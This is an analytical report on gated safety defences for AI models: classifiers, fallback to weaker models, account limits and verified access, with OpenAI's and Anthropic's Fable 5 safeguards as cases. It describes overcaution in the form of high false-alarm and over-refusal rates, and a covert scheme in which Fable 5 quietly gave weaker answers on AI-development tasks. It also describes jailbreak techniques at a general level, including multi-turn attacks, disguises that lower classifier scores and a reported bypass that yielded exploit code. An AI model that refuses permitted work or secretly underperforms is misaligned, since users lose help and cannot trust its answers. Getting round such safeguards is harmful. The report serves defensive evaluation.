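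An account limit stays in place after the flagged request, so it is useful against attackers who keep trying. But a biologist whose normal work keeps triggering the detector may lose access for tasks unrelated to biology.

### When a weaker model is a safe substitute

Fallback reduces harm only if the weaker model lacks the ability that makes the request dangerous. In the earlier hypothetical example, an attack did 1,000 units of harm without intervention and 200 with fallback. Suppose instead that the weaker model is nearly as dangerous and leaves 900 units. By the tier-boundary formula, fallback is then better than no action above an attack probability of

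1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 0.0099,

and blocking is better than fallback above

9 / (9 + 900) ≈ 0.0099.

The two thresholds coincide, so there is no range in which fallback is the best choice.

A developer therefore has to test the weaker model for the specific dangerous ability rather than rely on its lower general score. Fallback to a weaker model probably protects better against cyberattacks than against requests for dangerous facts. A weaker model may fail at one of the many steps in a complex intrusion, but a model that plans badly may still be able to provide a dangerous recipe. The weaker model also needs good safeguards, since an older model may be easier to jailbreak.

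### Different defences for different levels of risk

*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to choose between defences. A small classifier reads the model's last layer and estimates the probability that the prompt is harmful and the probability that it is safe. If "harmful" leads by more than 0.7, the user gets a fixed refusal. If "safe" leads by more than 0.7, a "twin", which is a copy of the model with extra safety training, answers alone. Otherwise, the original model and the twin begin the answer together. Assuming the two probabilities add up to 1, the system refuses when the probability of harm is above 0.85 and uses the twin alone when it is below 0.15.

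The twin's training data included 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In about half of the training examples, the refusal came after the beginning of a harmful answer, so the twin learned to stop partway through. Fang and colleagues also trained it on the original model's answers to harmless requests to preserve its ordinary abilities.

For uncertain prompts, the system compares the probabilities that the two models give to possible next tokens. If these are similar enough, it combines them:

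P = 0.2 × P(original) + 0.8 × P(twin).

If they differ too much, the twin alone chooses the token. The system does this only for the first two tokens, which strongly influence whether the answer becomes a refusal.

SafeThinker reduced the success rates of five kinds of jailbreak from 7–23% to 0–0.2% on Llama-3-8B, and from 28–85% to 0–9.4% on Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on school mathematics problems changed by about one percentage point or less. Conversation ratings fell slightly, from 6.56 to 6.39 out of 10 on Llama and from 7.01 to 6.92 on Qwen. Llama's accuracy at writing database queries fell from 97.0% to 92.9%.

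Even prompts that look safe go to the twin, so no user gets the original model's normal answers. When Fang and colleagues sent apparently safe prompts to the original Llama model instead, one kind of attack succeeded 38–43% of the time, compared with 3–6% for the full system. The classifier often mistook those attacks for safe prompts.

The routing was very sensitive to the threshold. On Qwen, with the threshold at 0.7, the gate treated 937 of 951 jailbreak prompts as uncertain and all 1,572 database questions as safe. With the threshold at 0.8, it treated all the database questions as uncertain too. A small shift in the classifier's scores could therefore change how the gate treats a whole category of harmless work.

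The results do not show how much the gate helps. On Llama, a version that treated every prompt as uncertain stopped the same five kinds of jailbreak just as well, but Fang and colleagues did not report answer-quality scores for it. They also did not test harmless questions with alarming wording, where over-refusal is most likely.

### A risk score for the whole conversation

An attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, therefore designed a defence for government chatbots that carries a risk score r from one message to the next:

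r(new) = r(old) + 0.4da + 0.15k + 0.2e + 0.03m.

Here d measures how far the topic has drifted, a measures how closely the message resembles hostile requests, and e measures escalation. The value of k is 1 if the message contains a sign of manipulation and 0 otherwise, and m is the number of such signs so far. The score stays between 0 and 1, and a clearly harmless message lowers it by 0.03.

Suppose d, a and e are all 0.5 and the message contains the first sign of manipulation. The score rises by 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.03 = 0.38. A second message of the same kind adds 0.41, bringing the total to 0.79. If the first message was a false alarm, the user would need 13 clearly harmless messages after it to return the score to zero.

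The gate has three responses:

- **Pass:** no detector reacts, and the chatbot answers normally.
- **Flag:** only the detector that reads the meaning of messages reacts. The chatbot still answers, but the system logs the exchange, asks other models to check it and marks it for human review.
- **Block:** a second detector confirms the first, the first reacts to at least two messages, or r is above 0.5. The user gets a refusal and an offer of help from a person.

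Patil simulated four of the seven planned layers of the defence on 1,436 scripted requests and conversations.

| Test set | Passed | Flagged | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual attacks over many messages (70) | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Harmful requests from HarmBench (416) | 28.8% | 54.3% | 16.8% |
| Harmful requests from JailbreakBench (100) | 53.0% | 45.0% | 2.0% |
| Benign requests from JailbreakBench (100) | 83.0% | 17.0% | 0% |
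| XSTest prompts (450) | 86.7% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Benign conversations of several messages (150) | 86.0% | 0% | 14.0% |

*Selected results from Patil.*

The main results are a detection rate of 72.9% and an "effective" false alarm rate of 2.9%, but the first counts attacks that the system flagged or blocked, while the second counts only the benign inputs it blocked. Blocking alone stopped 29.3% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 2.9%. Counting flags as well raises these rates to 72.9% and 13.8%.

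The 2.9% false alarm rate is also an average over very different inputs. All 21 wrongly blocked inputs were conversations of several messages, a type the system blocked 14% of the time. A real chatbot that mostly holds such conversations could have a false alarm rate much closer to 14%. The risk score was probably not the main cause, since it never rose above 0.276 in these conversations. A separate detector of unusual behaviour flagged 10.7% of them, even though Patil had used the same conversations to define normal behaviour.

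Patil treats all 450 XSTest prompts as safe, but the standard set includes 200 unsafe prompts. If Patil used that set, the system blocked none of the unsafe prompts, and the overall false alarm rate was about 4%.

The most promising result is that the system stopped every gradual attack, but these were scripts Patil had generated, which did not adapt to the defence. Scripted attacks can be easier to detect than real ones. In Patil's own comparison, the system detected 70% of scripted attacks in the style of JailbreakBench but only 47% of the real JailbreakBench requests. The simulation also left out the extra models and human reviewers, so it is unknown how many flagged attacks they would have stopped.

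### Choosing an action under a risk limit

In *SAGE*, Eslamimehr (2026) proposes a gate that estimates the consequences of each possible response. The gate can choose a normal answer, a bounded answer, a refusal with a safe alternative, an internal review, or an incident process that people have already authorised. It first rules out any response whose risk of catastrophe is above a fixed limit. From the rest, it chooses the one that does the least harm through wrongful denial, loss of privacy, delay and work for reviewers. If every response is above the limit, it chooses the least risky.

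To allow for errors in its probabilities, SAGE mixes the expected harm with the worst case:

K = (1 − ε) × expected harm + ε × worst possible harm,

where harm ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is the weight on the worst case. Suppose a request has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, a normal answer would then do a harm of 1, and ε is 0.02. For a normal answer, K is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.03. If a bounded answer would do only a tenth as much harm, its K is about 0.003. With a limit of 0.01, the gate rules out the normal answer but allows the bounded one.

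The tier-boundary formula would let a large enough benefit to honest users outweigh the risk. SAGE does not allow this, so a developer never has to state how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one catastrophe. But choosing the limit still involves much the same trade-off, because a lower limit denies more honest users a normal answer.

SAGE sends a request to review if its classifier is too uncertain or if the two least risky responses have almost the same risk, and it refuses the request if no review is available. The second condition needs repair because it also applies to harmless requests. If a user asks for a lentil soup recipe, every response has a risk close to zero, so SAGE would send the request to review or refuse it.

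Eslamimehr also shows why adding more detectors has limited value if they can all fail for the same reason. Let γ be the probability of a shared failure. If each detector otherwise misses attacks independently with probability ε_j, the probability that all of them miss is at most

γ + (1 − γ) × (ε_1 × ε_2 × …).

Three independent detectors that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance that they all fail together, the combined miss rate rises to about 2.1%, and adding more detectors with the same weakness cannot bring it below 2%. CivicShield may have this problem because several of its layers depend on the same language model to measure the meaning of messages.

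SAGE's runtime controls exist only as a specification. Eslamimehr sent 84 test prompts to each of ten commercial models without SAGE in front of them, so the study gives no false alarm rate or miss rate for SAGE's gate. Only 449 of 1,588 attempts to judge the models' answers succeeded.

### OpenAI's extra checks and rerouting

OpenAI uses most of these responses in its products. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, extra automated checks apply to some requests in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies use the models. The checks delay the answer, and the user may not receive it if it fails them.

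In an earlier version of the article, written for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described two triggers: the content of the current request or answer, and a high volume of recent requests that its systems had flagged as risky. The second could lead to checks on everything the user sent to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. These checks were temporary but had no fixed duration, and new flags could extend them.

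Users who did not want to wait could sometimes send the same request to GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without the extra check. Letting users choose this fallback is safe only if Luna cannot provide the help the check is meant to stop. By about the end of July 2026, OpenAI had removed the passages about Luna and account-wide checks, so the current wording does not show whether either is still in use.

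OpenAI's automatic rerouting dates from GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), an independent guide to Codex from April, reports that OpenAI sent suspicious requests from this model to GPT-5.2, which was less capable in cybersecurity, and told the user. The case for this fallback was uncertain, because OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex the High classification as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. If the two models had similar abilities, rerouting would have done little to limit attackers.

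In November 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its systems could still block, slow or reroute cybersecurity requests. It warned that users might see a message about a "fallback model" but did not name it. Anthropic also uses a fallback model for Claude Fable 5.

### Limits on accounts

OpenAI's limits on accounts differ by subject and model. For biology and chemistry requests to GPT-5 through the API, OpenAI says it may first hold back an answer until a check is complete. If it is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, and the company running the application has given each user an identifier, it blocks that user from its models. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a false alarm at this stage can shut out a legitimate user indefinitely. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning, then cuts off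 the organisation's access to GPT-5 if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

The API rules for cybersecurity name GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, enough suspicious activity can lead to a temporary loss of access. If the organisation provides user identifiers, the limit can apply to one user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, everyone in the organisation can lose access because of one person's requests. Users can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends.

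OpenAI added a milder response with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Flagged users keep their access, but those who are honest may get less help with sensitive work.

### Verified access

Security professionals often need answers that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. Verified users face fewer restrictions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks GPT-5.5 to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw to check that a repair has worked. With standard access, either the system flags the chat or the model declines.

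The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. As of November 2026, OpenAI reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for users with Blue access. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra keep their standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. Organisations with Red access can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

Individuals who want Blue access need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for their account. These requirements make it harder for an attacker to open new accounts after a block, but they also exclude some legitimate researchers. Daybreak is also not available in every region. Approved users can still have a request blocked if it looks offensive or too ambiguous, or if they forget to turn Daybreak on.

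### Complaints about false alarms

Developers have complained that Codex flagged ordinary or defensive work as a cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had warned at the launch of Trusted Access that security professionals might be affected while it adjusted its monitors. A Hacker News commenter attributed a group of wrongful flags on GPT-5.3-Codex to a bug that appeared to have been fixed. If that is right, raising the detection threshold would not have prevented those flags.

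OpenAI acknowledges that its current API checks may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work. It expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic but gives no figure. Even a small portion could include requests from many security professionals.

Users can report a mistake with a thumbs-down button or contact support if clearly legitimate requests keep failing. In its guidance for GPT-5.6, OpenAI noted that pressing the button did not immediately remove account-wide checks, so a wrongly flagged user could report the error and still wait longer for every answer.

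In August 2026 OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed verification check. By November some users could try again, but support staff still could not overturn a decision. OpenAI also apologised for a technical error in verification that had led it to remove Blue access from some individual accounts. Those users had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

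## Where the lines were drawn for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a gate that sends flagged requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards so that the public can use it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Between June and September, Anthropic moved the boundaries of Fable 5's safeguards several times, sometimes to stop more attacks and sometimes to interfere with fewer honest users.

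### The launch design

At launch, if the classifiers linked a request to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, it went to Claude Opus 4.8 and the user saw a notice. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the cybersecurity screening is a cascade modelled on the company's earlier one, with an activation probe as its first stage. The API returned a refusal with a reason for flagged requests, unless the developer had set up a fallback.

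Opus 4.8 was a reasonable fallback for cybersecurity because it was much less capable there. In one of Anthropic's tests, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Without safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The newer Opus 5 later succeeded in 52.4%. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, while biology requests now go to Opus 5. Cybersecurity requests probably stayed with Opus 4.8 because Opus 5 is much better at writing exploits.

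Anthropic deliberately drew the lines broadly. The classifiers covered offensive cyber tasks in general, because a cyberattack involves more than writing an exploit. In biology, the company had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. Mythos-class models had beaten specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that might also help someone design a dangerous virus. Most biology and chemistry requests therefore went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic accepted the resulting false alarms partly because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

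Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure counts sessions instead of requests and includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so it is not a false alarm rate. Honest users probably account for nearly all of these sessions. If 5% of sessions involved a fallback and one session in a thousand was an attempt at misuse, at least 98% of the affected sessions would have belonged to honest users.

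### What users and testers received

Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after the launch. Fable 5 soon answered it normally.

In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside tester gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice exam questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes. They also blocked 11 on virology, 9 on college chemistry and 8 on college medicine, but none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The write-up stresses that the classifiers blocked more questions on high-school biology than on virology, but with so few questions that difference could be chance. The overall pattern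 shows much more clearly that in June the biology classifier was reacting to a question's subject rather than its danger.

The same problem appeared in independent benchmarks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. One score counted the answers Opus 4.8 gave in Fable 5's place, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback answers and 55.56% without them, a drop from second place to 94th. The difference comes entirely from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 37.6% of the test.

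Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The loss falls almost entirely on scientists, so it barely shows in averages like this one. Fallback rates on other benchmarks depended heavily on content. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the rate was about 35%.

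One score reflects what people get in Anthropic's apps, which is the blend of two models, and the other reflects what developers get when they use the API without a fallback, which includes the refusals. Neither score measures how good Fable 5 itself is at biology, and both can change whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier.

### Four categories of cybersecurity use

After Fable 5 returned from a suspension in July, Anthropic published the policy behind its cybersecurity classifiers. The policy sorts requests mainly by how much answering them would help attackers compared with defenders.

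| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
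| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, education | Allow, and treat any block as a probable false alarm |

*Categories from Anthropic's policy for Fable 5, with selected examples.*

Prohibited use includes some things defenders regularly do, such as testing whether an attack can avoid detection. Anthropic blocks them anyway because they are common in real attacks and can do great harm.

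High-risk dual use is the hardest category to handle fairly. A penetration tester, whom a company hires to break into its systems, may send the same request as a criminal. A classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check who is asking or whose permission they have. Blocking the whole category therefore denies Fable 5's help to many professionals who legitimately need it. No improvement in the classifier would fix this without some way to identify users.

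The search for vulnerabilities, or flaws that an attacker could use, falls into two categories depending on how hard the flaw is to find. If many available models can find it, Fable 5's help adds little for attackers and gives defenders a chance to repair it. If only Fable 5 can find it, the help could be dangerous. The reasoning is sound, but the rule is awkward to apply because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

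### The safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company blocks some probably benign requests on purpose as a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A larger margin limits what a jailbreak can achieve. Suppose that requests become harmful at a score of 0.6, and that a disguise lowers any score by 0.2. With a threshold at 0.6, the disguise lets through requests with true scores of up to 0.8, many of them harmful. With a threshold at 0.3, the same disguise lets through only requests with true scores below 0.5, all of them probably benign. An attacker would need a much better disguise to reach anything dangerous. (The numbers are for illustration.)

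Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak reaches only the safety margin or borderline requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a class of them.

### Hidden safeguards on AI development

Users received no notice of one of the launch safeguards. Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up rival developers whose models might lack comparable protection, so it trained classifiers to detect tasks such as building the infrastructure that trains large language models. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

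Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access "appalling" and anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the claim that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own AI research, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, argued that the limits would also hold back research on diseases such as cancer, since much of that work now involves AI.

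Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* distinguishes the hidden safeguard from the visible ones. It accepts that Anthropic was entitled to filter cybersecurity and biology requests openly, even if that might be frustrating, and treats the limits on AI development as the damaging part.

Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms, which already forbade using Claude to build competing models. The day after the launch, it apologised for the secrecy but kept the restriction, and said flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category.

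Anthropic also warned that visible safeguards would cause more false alarms. With a visible fallback, attackers know immediately whether the classifier caught them, so they can adjust the request and try again. The classifier therefore has to catch many variations of a forbidden request, which makes it catch more innocent requests too. Attackers learn much less from a hidden safeguard, so it can target a narrower range of requests. Anthropic said it expected the extra false alarms to last while it improved the classifiers.

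The argument is plausible, but it is based only on how many users a safeguard affects, not how badly. Users who see a fallback can rephrase the request, switch models or report a mistake, but those who unknowingly receive a weakened answer may rely on it. The developer then never gets the report that would help it correct the classifier. Outsiders also could not check Anthropic's claim that the hidden version caused very few false alarms.

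### The suspension and the new classifier

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

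Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the demonstration, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic therefore classed the bypass as minor, but still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

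The new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. The 99% figure measures protection against one known technique, not attacks in general.

By Anthropic's own account, the trade-off is hard to justify by the direct harm it prevents. If weaker models give the same help, blocking it in Fable 5 prevents little damage, while the extra false alarms affect programmers, who are among the model's main users. But the bypass had led to the model being unavailable for nearly three weeks. For a developer, the consequences of missing a jailbreak include how governments react as well as what an attacker does with the answer.

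Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting the bypass as minor, but the comparison with other models is good evidence for its view because other developers can repeat it. The company also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extremely strong.

### Grading a jailbreak by severity

The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

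| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skill and many attempts | It works at once with little effort |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

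*Axes from Anthropic's draft of the scale.*

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers can raise this level, for example if the jailbreak has already produced a serious new vulnerability in widely used software, but cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, would score as severe because it would have given attackers something new. If a jailbreak led a present-day model to find the same vulnerability, it would score zero, because every scanner already detects it.

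The same reasoning explains why Anthropic saw the bypass reported by Amazon as minor. It also has the uncomfortable consequence that a jailbreak can become less severe because rival models have become more dangerous, even if the safeguards that failed have not improved. If every developer judges severity by comparison with the others' models, each can reasonably conclude that its own lapse adds little, even though together they have made attacks easier.

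Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as those that attackers are using against power grids or banks, it would start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed the severity.

### The biology revision

Biology had the broadest safeguards at launch, and Anthropic narrowed them on 7 August. In its tests, the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The company expected the largest drop in everyday health questions, such as interpreting lab results, and in biology education and clinical work.

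To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, or written rules, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. After consulting outside and internal experts, the team retrained the classifier on new examples.

Fable 5 still falls back when asked about dual-use subjects such as virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic does not recommend it for professional biology research or drug development. The company illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a treatment for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with similar work could come from a drug developer or from someone planning a poisoning.

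The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, including justified ones. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones and still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic gave no miss rate in the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the reduction came from better accuracy and how much from accepting more risk.

### Fable 5.1 and verified access

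When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it changed the rule on finding vulnerabilities. The model's *System Card* (2026) says that anyone may now use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but that searching for them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form of a program, is still blocked. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary. A classifier can probably apply this rule more reliably than the earlier one, because a request shows whether the code is source or binary but not how difficult the flaw is.

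Anthropic kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable in cybersecurity. Even so, it reports that the safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, though more than Opus 5's.

Professionals who need the blocked abilities can apply for verified access. Anthropic offers vetted life scientists a version of Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program. When Fable 5.1 came out, the equivalent programme for cybersecurity offered Opus 5, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1 soon. Large customers can also use Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs for a person to review. This lets defenders use the strongest model for one task without open-ended access to it.

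Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, so some of these boundaries may have moved again.

### Which error rates are public

Anthropic has published clearer figures on misses than on false alarms. In June it ran the cybersecurity classifiers on 410 attempts by the model to exploit flaws in a browser component, and they flagged 407. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done some work before the classifiers stopped it. Nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in that test. In another test, an automated attacker tried to get around the safeguards on short, mostly simple offensive tasks. It completed 5% of them with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its default safeguards.

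The results for Fable 5.1 were similar. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan obtained useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and 2 of 100 dual-use ones. Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, spent about 74 hours testing the safeguards and never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four sessions produced a working exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps.

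Most of the figures on false alarms are comparisons or totals. In a sample of traffic that a language model had judged to be purely defensive, Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly less than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. The launch announcement gives the share of sessions with a fallback, but not the share of those fallbacks that were mistakes. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of benign prompts on sensitive subjects in the Claude.ai app, but it ran that test without the extra classifiers, so the figure leaves out what is probably the main source of false alarms.

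Anthropic's billing rules offer some indirect evidence about false alarms. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model has written anything. It does not charge for such blocks in other areas, including cybersecurity, and explains that false alarm rates were lowest in the three areas it charges for. So by September, AI development had one of the three lowest false alarm rates, despite the warning about visibility in June.

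Anthropic counts a block as a false alarm only if it did not intend the block. If the classifier stops a hired penetration tester from writing an exploit, Anthropic counts the block as correct, even though the request was legitimate. A false alarm rate that counted every honest user who was blocked would be higher, and probably much higher in professional security work and biology.

### How other models draw the line in biology

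Other developers draw the line in biology very differently. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 52 models from ten developers. Experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts in three sets:

- **Catastrophe avoidance (249 prompts):** the most dangerous topics, such as detailed help with obtaining live high-risk pathogens. The team thinks models should refuse these for practically everyone.
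- **Dual-use research (149 prompts):** topics such as detailed methods for engineering viruses. Models should refuse these for the general public but answer verified scientists.
- **Related biology (144 prompts):** ordinary biology, along with harmless questions about risky subjects. Models should always answer these.

Correct refusal rates on the first two sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. No model with downloadable weights correctly refused more than 47.1%. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its wrongful refusals clustered around harmless questions close to the boundary, which suggests that it also has something like a safety margin.

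Refusal rates also varied among Anthropic's models. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly refused only 41.1% of the risky prompts, because Anthropic concentrates its strongest protection on its most capable models. Opus 4.8, which originally handled Fable 5's flagged biology requests, refused about 95%. A dangerous request that fell back to it would therefore usually have been refused again.

Marshall and colleagues tested four of the models in May and again on 2 July, with the same prompts and grading.

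| Model | Risky prompts refused, May | Risky prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

*Figures from Marshall and colleagues.*

Three of the four models changed considerably within weeks while keeping the same names. Gemini's improvement coincided with a switch to blocking by an API filter that had blocked nothing in May. The share of harmless prompts that each model answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, so Gemini gained a lot of protection with almost no effect on benign users, at least on these prompts.

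The benchmark used single, undisguised prompts in English, so it measures each developer's policy rather than resistance to jailbreaks. It also counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if the answer is wrong or useless to an attacker. The prompts reflect the judgement of the experts who wrote them. By their standard, most models answered every prompt on one of the dangerous topics, and even the four strictest models answered most of them.

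Strict safeguards on one model also protect less when other models have lax ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts, so someone Claude refuses can ask another model. By the reasoning of the Log4Shell example, a block prevents harm mainly where no easily available model can give equally good help. This is a reason to concentrate Fable 5's safeguards on what only the strongest models can do, and to accept fewer false alarms on everything else.

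## Testing a gated defence

Testing has to establish how well the defence enforces the developer's chosen boundaries and how much it hinders honest users. No single number can measure both. A sound test runs one system with fixed thresholds and reports at least five measurements.

| Measurement | Prompts to use | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success through the whole system | Many kinds of jailbreak | A detector's miss rate counts attacks that the model would refuse anyway |
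| False alarm rate on real traffic | Prompts from actual users | Nobody knows how many people the defence will affect |
| False alarm rate on hard benign prompts | Harmless questions near the boundary, and real work by experts | The average hides the people who bear most of the loss |
| Answer quality, with and without a false alarm | Benign tasks | A defence can make answers worse without refusing anything |
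| Delay | Benign tasks | A good average hides long waits for flagged users |

*SelfGrader* (2026), which presents a jailbreak detector, reports a similar set of measures: the share of attacks that get past the detector, the share that get past both the detector and the model, the false alarm rate, the added delay and the memory used.

*AlcaTRAz* shows why safety and usefulness should be tested together. A judge model scored answers from 33 open models on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means a complete answer to the request. The comparison included Llama Guard, a text classifier; RA-LLM, which randomly drops parts of the prompt; and Goal Prioritization, which tells the model to put safety first.

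| Defence | Average score on attacks | Attacks scoring 8–10 | Average score on benign questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.65 | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| Llama Guard | 1.30 | 6.0% | 1.10 |
| RA-LLM | 5.52 | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization | 5.98 | 54.8% | 5.70 |
| AlcaTRAz | 4.48 | 26.9% | 8.35 |

*Figures from AlcaTRAz.*

Llama Guard looks by far the safest, but in this set-up it also stopped the models from answering most benign questions. The team warns that its own thresholds and implementation may explain this. RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization lowered the average score on attacks but slightly raised the share of the most harmful answers, so two measures of safety can give conflicting results.

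### Measuring the whole system

Zhang and colleagues, who built the detector MTK, calculate the success of attacks through the whole system as

attack success rate without the detector × (1 − detection rate).

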